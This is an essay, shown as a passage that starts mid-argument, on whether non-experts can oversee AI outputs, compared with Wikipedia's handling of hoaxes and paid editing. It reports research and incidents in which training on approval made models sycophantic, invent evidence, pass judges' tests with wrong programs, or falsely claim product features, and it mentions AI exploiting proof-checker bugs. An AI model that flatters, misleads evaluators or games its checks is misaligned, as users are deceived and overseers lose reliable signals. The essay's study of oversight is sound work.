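The specialists have to be very reliable, because the formula multiplies their mistakes. Suppose that in 15 of the example's 1,000 judgments, they wrongly ruled out the AI's correct diagnosis. The count would rise to 90 of 765, and the estimated accuracy would fall from the correct 70% to about 65%.

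The method also needs a list of possible answers in advance, which doesn't exist for a legal memo or a research plan. Laypeople can sometimes rule out an answer too, for example by finding that a case it cites doesn't exist. But the formula wouldn't work for them, because it requires that every wrong answer be equally likely to be caught. Laypeople would catch invented cases far more often than misread precedents, so an AI that made only the second kind of mistake would look almost perfect.

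## Does the evidence carry over from Wikipedia to AI?

Some of the evidence carries over. On Wikipedia, people without subject expertise do useful work when they can check claims against sources and easily undo mistakes, and the same should hold for AI outputs that meet those conditions. But AI errors may be harder to notice than those of Wikipedia newcomers, who have rarely learned which mistakes editors overlook. Developers train AI systems to produce answers that people approve of, and this can favor errors that people miss.

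### The gloomy argument

The gloomy argument has a single step: novices' edits lower the quality of articles, so non-experts can't oversee AI.

The premise is uncertain because Gorbatai's evidence for it is observational. Even if the premise were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because Gorbatai's novices were writing text rather than rating it, and they may have known their subjects well. Someone who couldn't write a paragraph about how a suspension bridge carries its load can still notice that the paragraph gives two different opening dates for the bridge.

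An experiment on rating gives better support for pessimism about non-expert oversight. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied Wikipedia hoaxes, which are articles about invented people, places or events. They made 320 pairs from 64 long-lived hoaxes and 64 genuine articles that looked similar. Ten paid raters per pair tried to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. The raters were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect the shorter article, although the hoax was more often the longer one.

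This is good evidence that people who judge an article by reading it alone are easy to fool. But a program that also considered the author's earlier edits and how often other articles mentioned the subject got 86% of the same pairs right. When Kumar and colleagues restricted the program to the article's appearance, it did no better than guessing. The most useful evidence was outside the text, and a volunteer could look at much of it without knowing anything about the subject. The raters might have done much better if the experiment had let them see that evidence.

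The most useful of these checks is to look at the author's history. People often register a Wikipedia account specifically to create a hoax, so an author with no history is grounds for suspicion. AI raters can't use this check because the same model writes both sound and unsound answers.

### The hopeful argument

The hopeful argument has three premises:

1. People without subject expertise have built and maintained good Wikipedia articles.
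2. They could do this because errors are cheap to undo, claims have to cite sources, experienced editors follow up, and many people see each page.
3. People who oversee AI outputs have the same conditions.

If all three are true, non-experts can oversee AI.

The first premise is hard to establish because hardly any study recorded what the editors knew. An anonymous doctor may have written a good article on a disease, in which case the article is only evidence that Wikipedia attracts experts. The studies of Farzan and Kraut's psychology students and of volunteers who review drafts on subjects they don't know offer some support, but neither measured accuracy. The evidence supports the weaker premise that non-experts do much of the writing and maintenance while experts contribute an unknown share.

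The second premise is an explanation, and nobody has tested it by removing one condition at a time. Some hoaxes survived all four conditions. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened, kept its Good Article status for about five years before someone exposed it in 2012. Page views also expose hoaxes less reliably than the premise suggests. If every view had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a hoax, only about one hoax in 22,000 would survive 10,000 views, but 24 of the 21,218 hoaxes that Kumar and colleagues studied had more than 10,000.

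Still, volunteers caught most of the known hoaxes quickly. Patrollers, trusted editors who inspect new articles, looked at 80% of new articles within an hour of creation, and editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that inspection. A hoax that lasted a day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. These figures, which exclude any undiscovered hoaxes, suggest that the second premise is roughly right but overstates the role of casual readers and understates that of people who look for problems.

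The third premise is the weakest. A private AI answer may have only one reader, who has no experienced colleague to ask, and an AI agent may act before anyone has looked. A defender can reply that developers control many of these conditions, since they can require sources, delay risky actions and send samples to specialists. Those measures could address some of the differences from Wikipedia, but not how training affects which mistakes a model makes.

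### Training on approval

Suppose a reviewer tends to miss a certain kind of mistake. On Wikipedia, those mistakes stay in the articles. But if a developer trains a model on that reviewer's verdicts, the model may start making more of them.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's score from the reward model and β is how hard the developer pushes for high scores. If answers that agree with false beliefs score higher on average than answers that correct them, even mild training makes the model more sycophantic.

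For example, suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, and the model agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time before training. If all answers of the same kind get the same score, the standard formula for pairwise choices makes the agreeing answer's score higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by (55/45)^β, with these results:

| β | How often the model agrees with the mistake |
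|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

The raters only slightly preferred agreement, but the model now agrees with the mistake most of the time. Hiring more raters with the same preference would not reduce this error. The effect depends on how often the model agreed with the mistake before training. If it did so only 0.1% of the time, it would do so less than 1% of the time after training at β = 10.

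Shapira and colleagues found that such differences in reward were common in their experiments and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derived a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from rising. Developers can make such a correction only for a bias that someone has noticed.

The best-known experiment with human judges is older and has serious flaws. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about stories and to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups saw outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which.

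| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The judges approved more outputs, although the outputs were hardly any more accurate. In the first row, the judges ended up less accurate than if they had guessed at random between the two answers. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models sometimes invented evidence from the stories, and wrote partly wrong programs that passed the judges' tests.

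Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model didn't have enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the stories. Training could therefore make the model's answers sound right, with little chance of making them more accurate. When the researchers supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human judging, so the other results are doubtful but not refuted.

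The flawed version may still be a fair model of a rater who knows no pharmacology and has no sources. Such a rater is much like a reward model that has never seen the story, since both can only judge whether an argument sounds good. The comparison also makes the corrected version encouraging, because training on what people preferred made the model more accurate when the evidence was available.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared shopping assistants built on small Llama models before and after training aimed at immediate user satisfaction. They controlled what the assistant knew about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted. When the product lacked the feature, the share of replies claiming it did have it rose from 11.8% to 67.9% after training. When the assistant had no information either way, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

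Suppose the assistant knew the product had the feature in a third of cases, knew it didn't in another third, and had no information in the rest. Then 73% of its claims that the feature was present would have been well founded before training, compared with 39% afterwards. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model treated as true, and concluded that after training its claims depended less on the truth, though it was no worse at recognising the truth. The models were small, and a careful developer would reward more than immediate satisfaction, but a customer's approval is clearly a poor test of a claim the customer can't check.

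Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

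The results of OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release.

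This was not a controlled experiment, so the clicks may have mattered less than the other changes. But the people who came closest to noticing the problem were experienced designers who knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave. Like Wikipedia's veteran editors, these designers had process expertise, and OpenAI says it should have paid closer attention to them.

Users may not notice sycophancy, or may like it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or other harm. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the conversation also increased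 their trust in the AI. If sycophancy makes people trust a model more, they will rate sycophantic answers more highly.

### Hoaxers and paid editors

Hoaxers on Wikipedia also aim for approval at the expense of accuracy, since they want their articles to survive. The successful ones tend to write articles that look substantial. Kumar and colleagues found that long-lived, frequently viewed hoaxes were nearly twice as long as genuine articles. In the rating experiment, the third of hoaxes that people found hardest to identify were typically about 2.7 times as long as the easiest third, and had more links and formatting. Editors seem to rely on similar cues, because the genuine articles they wrongly flagged as hoaxes looked even less like normal Wikipedia articles than the real hoaxes did.

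Hoaxes are much rarer than ordinary vandalism, but *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) describes them as the subtler threat. *Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia* (2019) describes coordinated groups and automated accounts as common ways to spread false information online, and concludes that Wikipedia's main defence is its patrollers and other volunteers.

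Undisclosed paid editing is probably the closest parallel to training an AI on human approval. Wikimedia's terms of use require paid editors to disclose who is paying them, but some don't. Suppose a public relations firm edits articles for fifty clients. It can see which flattering sentences other editors remove and word the next article differently. It can also mislead readers without lying, by citing real newspaper profiles and leaving out a lawsuit. A reviewer who checks every citation will find nothing wrong unless they also search for what is missing. Successful undisclosed paid editing looks like ordinary editing, so it is very hard to measure how often it works.

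Wikipedia's reviewers therefore deal with dishonest edits as well as honest mistakes. But even a busy firm learns from a limited number of edits, while a developer can train a model on a very large number of judgments and then release it to millions of people. Wikipedia's editors can also block a dishonest account and inspect everything it wrote. When the model itself is the problem, the developer has to retrain or replace it, and someone has to work out which earlier answers the problem affected.

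### Volume and irreversible actions

Wikipedia is short of reviewers even though people wrote most of its text, and AI systems write far faster than people. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, raters checked about 25 sentences an hour. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had received one ten-sentence answer a week, checking every sentence once would have taken about 5 million full-time raters.

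Developers can check a random sample instead, which works well for common errors. Checking a thousand sentences takes about 40 hours and, if the raters judge them correctly, measures a 10% error rate to within about two percentage points. Sampling is much less useful for rare but dangerous errors. If one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 answers has only about a 1% chance of including one.

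Specialists also struggle to keep up. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, some with computer-checkable code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, noted in November that people had not yet run all the recommended tests on many of them. Its author had no reason to expect failures, however.

Reversibility is another difference. A revert restores a Wikipedia article exactly. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, but it could not undo whatever people had done on the sycophantic version's advice. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending messages and buying things, can do irreversible harm without anyone acting on their advice.

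Wikipedia can publish first and check later because a bad sentence usually does little damage before someone removes it. An irreversible action needs a check beforehand, so an agent can't take such actions faster than its supervisor can approve them. If an agent takes 600 actions a day and a person can check 25 an hour, checking them all takes 24 hours. If only 30 of the actions are irreversible, checking those takes a little over an hour. Checking only those 30 depends on identifying them correctly, which isn't always easy. Deleting a file, for example, may seem reversible until someone discovers there is no backup.

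### The premises in four cases

How far non-experts can oversee AI depends on the task. The conditions behind Wikipedia's success are present to very different degrees in these four cases:

| Case | Can someone undo an error? | Can a layperson check it? | Who else looks at it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary with citations | Yes, until someone relies on it | Mostly | Other readers, if it is public |
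| Medical advice without sources | Not once the patient has acted | Rarely | Usually nobody |
| Agent making purchases | Sometimes, with a refund | Price and product details | Usually nobody |
| Proof checked by computer | Yes | With checking software | Anyone with enough computing power |

The cited summary is the closest to Wikipedia, because a careful layperson can compare each sentence with its source. At the speed of Jain and colleagues' raters, a 40-sentence summary would take about an hour and a half to check. The checker also has to read enough of the sources to notice what the summary leaves out. Training will reward accurate citations if raters routinely do this work, and citations that look right if they only glance at the footnotes. Many well-made Wikipedia hoaxes also link to outside sources, some real and some invented.

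Medical advice without sources meets almost none of the conditions. Suppose someone writes that their chest hurts after exercise and they think they strained a muscle. A model that agrees will probably please them, but their satisfaction doesn't show whether their heart is healthy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to be warmer raised their error rate by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and 11 points when the user stated a belief.

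Paying experts to do the rating may not be enough either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* reports that when experts rated mental-health answers, their agreement about how well the answers handled boundaries was only 0.087, where 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. Averaging such ratings can produce a score that none of the experts would defend. Requiring sources would let a layperson check a claim such as a drug's maximum dose, but not whether general advice is right for a particular patient.

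An agent that makes purchases is in between. If someone asks it for a laptop under $900 with a particular port, they can check the price, the delivery address and the manufacturer's list of ports before paying. They should look at the shop's page and not just the agent's description, since Liang and colleagues' assistants became much more likely to claim features that products lacked.

Checking every purchase would defeat the purpose of having an AI agent buy things. If 2% of purchases are wrong and the buyer can't return them, a check that catches these errors saves an average of $18 on a $900 laptop but 20 cents on a $10 cable. It makes sense to let the agent buy cheap or refundable things up to a spending limit and ask permission for the rest. Developers can supply some of the reversibility that Wikipedia has by default, although someone who must approve dozens of purchases a day will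 probably stop reading the requests.

The computer-checked proof is the most favourable case, even though its subject is by far the hardest. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step of an argument. At one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days just to read it. One independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

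The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on four grounds:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

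Only the first of these requires knowledge of number theory, and it concerns a short statement, not the 17 million lines of proof, but it is essential. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The version looks right, but the set of numbers it uses includes zero in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this, but a layperson probably wouldn't. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

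Training a model against a proof checker also differs from training it on approval, because a persuasive argument with a missing step fails the check. A model could still be rewarded for exploiting a bug in the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, though he had not seen an agent try to exploit one without being asked. He had just built con-leche, one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof. It comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

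A layperson can therefore rely on the certification without understanding the proof. How much experts are still needed depends on how much they have to read to understand the theorem's formal statement. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Lean's expert-checked mathematics library, but the statement of another AI-proved theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In mid-November 2026, Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most difficult definitions.
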